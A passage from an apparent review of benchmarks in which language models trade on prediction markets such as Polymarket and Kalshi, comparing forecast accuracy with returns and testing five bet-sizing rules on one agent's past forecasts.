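The models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. The paper attributes the difference to the platform's design, because on Polymarket the models could search the whole exchange for markets. But they also traded far less there, making 481 trades in a month, compared with 2,916 in two months on Kalshi. One model made no trades on Polymarket. Because a model that leaves its $10,000 untouched loses nothing, return per dollar staked would show whether the Polymarket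 trades were any better, but return on the whole account doesn't.

Four newer models made simulated trades for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 6.0% on Polymarket and placed no trades on Kalshi, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% on Polymarket. Every simulated order was filled, but exchanges often rejected real orders because nobody was selling at the requested price. Three days of trading under these conditions is not enough to rank the models.

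Score gaps for the same models would help separate forecasting from trading. The April 23, 2026 version of *Foresight Arena* reports such gaps for five similar models, with Claude Opus 4.5 first and GLM-4.7 last. It presents them as results of a live test, but the figures match those from the simulation with invented agents described earlier, so they are unreliable evidence about real models.

Two benchmarks model trading costs more closely. *PolyBench* (2026) combines forecasts with recorded order books. According to *Beyond Forecasting*, most models tested on it lost money under realistic conditions, even when they stated their probabilities with confidence. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays order books from four Kalshi episodes in cryptocurrency, weather and sports, with maker and taker fees. It compares a random trader, the small model GPT-4.1 nano, and a simple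 rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average. Frequent trading could do worse because of costs and settlement losses, while strategies that allowed for fees could stay competitive in volatile markets. The simple rule doesn't forecast the event, so its success is evidence about execution rather than forecasting ability.

*The losing winner* (2025), by Jang, Kim and Zhang, varies the forecaster instead. It trains a model to predict outcomes correctly and trades on the predictions with a fixed rule. According to the summary in *Beyond Forecasting*, the training improved accuracy but could make returns worse, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%. Accuracy here means how often the model picks the right outcome, and a model that is usually right can still lose money by paying too much for its bets. The experiment therefore suggests that rewarding correct picks can hurt returns,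 but it doesn't show that better probabilities do.

### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

*Beyond Forecasting* holds the forecasts fixed and changes only the trading rule, as Gu and colleagues did in their comparison of stakes, but it also tests filters that reject some trades. It reuses 58 past forecasts from a Polymarket agent, each of which implied that a contract was underpriced. It values any position that hadn't resolved by the end at its market price.

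| Rule | Trades | Return on stake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7 to +3.2 |
| Same total, dollars in proportion to disagreement | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8 to −29.2 |
| $10 if the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1 to +6.8 |
| $10 after the agent's own filters | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6 to +11.5 |
| Quarter Kelly after the same filters | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8 to +30.0 |

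The agent's filters reject trades for reasons such as thin markets or outdated data. They removed 16 trades that had lost $42 on $160, a 26% loss.

In the second row, sizing bets by disagreement lowered the return by 45 points compared with equal bets, whereas Gu and colleagues found that it raised the five best models' returns by 20 to 30 points. The quality of the forecasts explains much of this difference. The agent's Brier score was 0.329 on the markets that had resolved, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Its largest disagreements with the price were mostly mistakes, and sizing by disagreement puts the most money on those bets. The effect was milder among the weaker models in the 2026 ranking. Of the nine whose score gap was below −0.01, seven did worse with Brier-sized bets than with equal ones, though never by a clear margin.

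The number of contracts in a Brier-sized bet is proportional to the forecaster's disagreement with the market, while under the rule in *Beyond Forecasting* the number of dollars spent is proportional to it. The dollar rule puts much more weight on mistakes about longshots.

Quarter Kelly also stakes more on larger disagreements, and it turned a small loss on the filtered trades into a gain. *Beyond Forecasting* takes this as a sign that careful selection has to come before sizing. That reading is sensible, but it rests on only 42 trades, and the interval was calculated as if every trade were independent, although some concern related events. When the researchers added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent, the return with $10 stakes was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. They couldn't use the earlier trades to retest the filters or the quarter-Kelly stakes, because the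 archive contains only trades that the agent selected and the agent had a much larger bankroll at the time.
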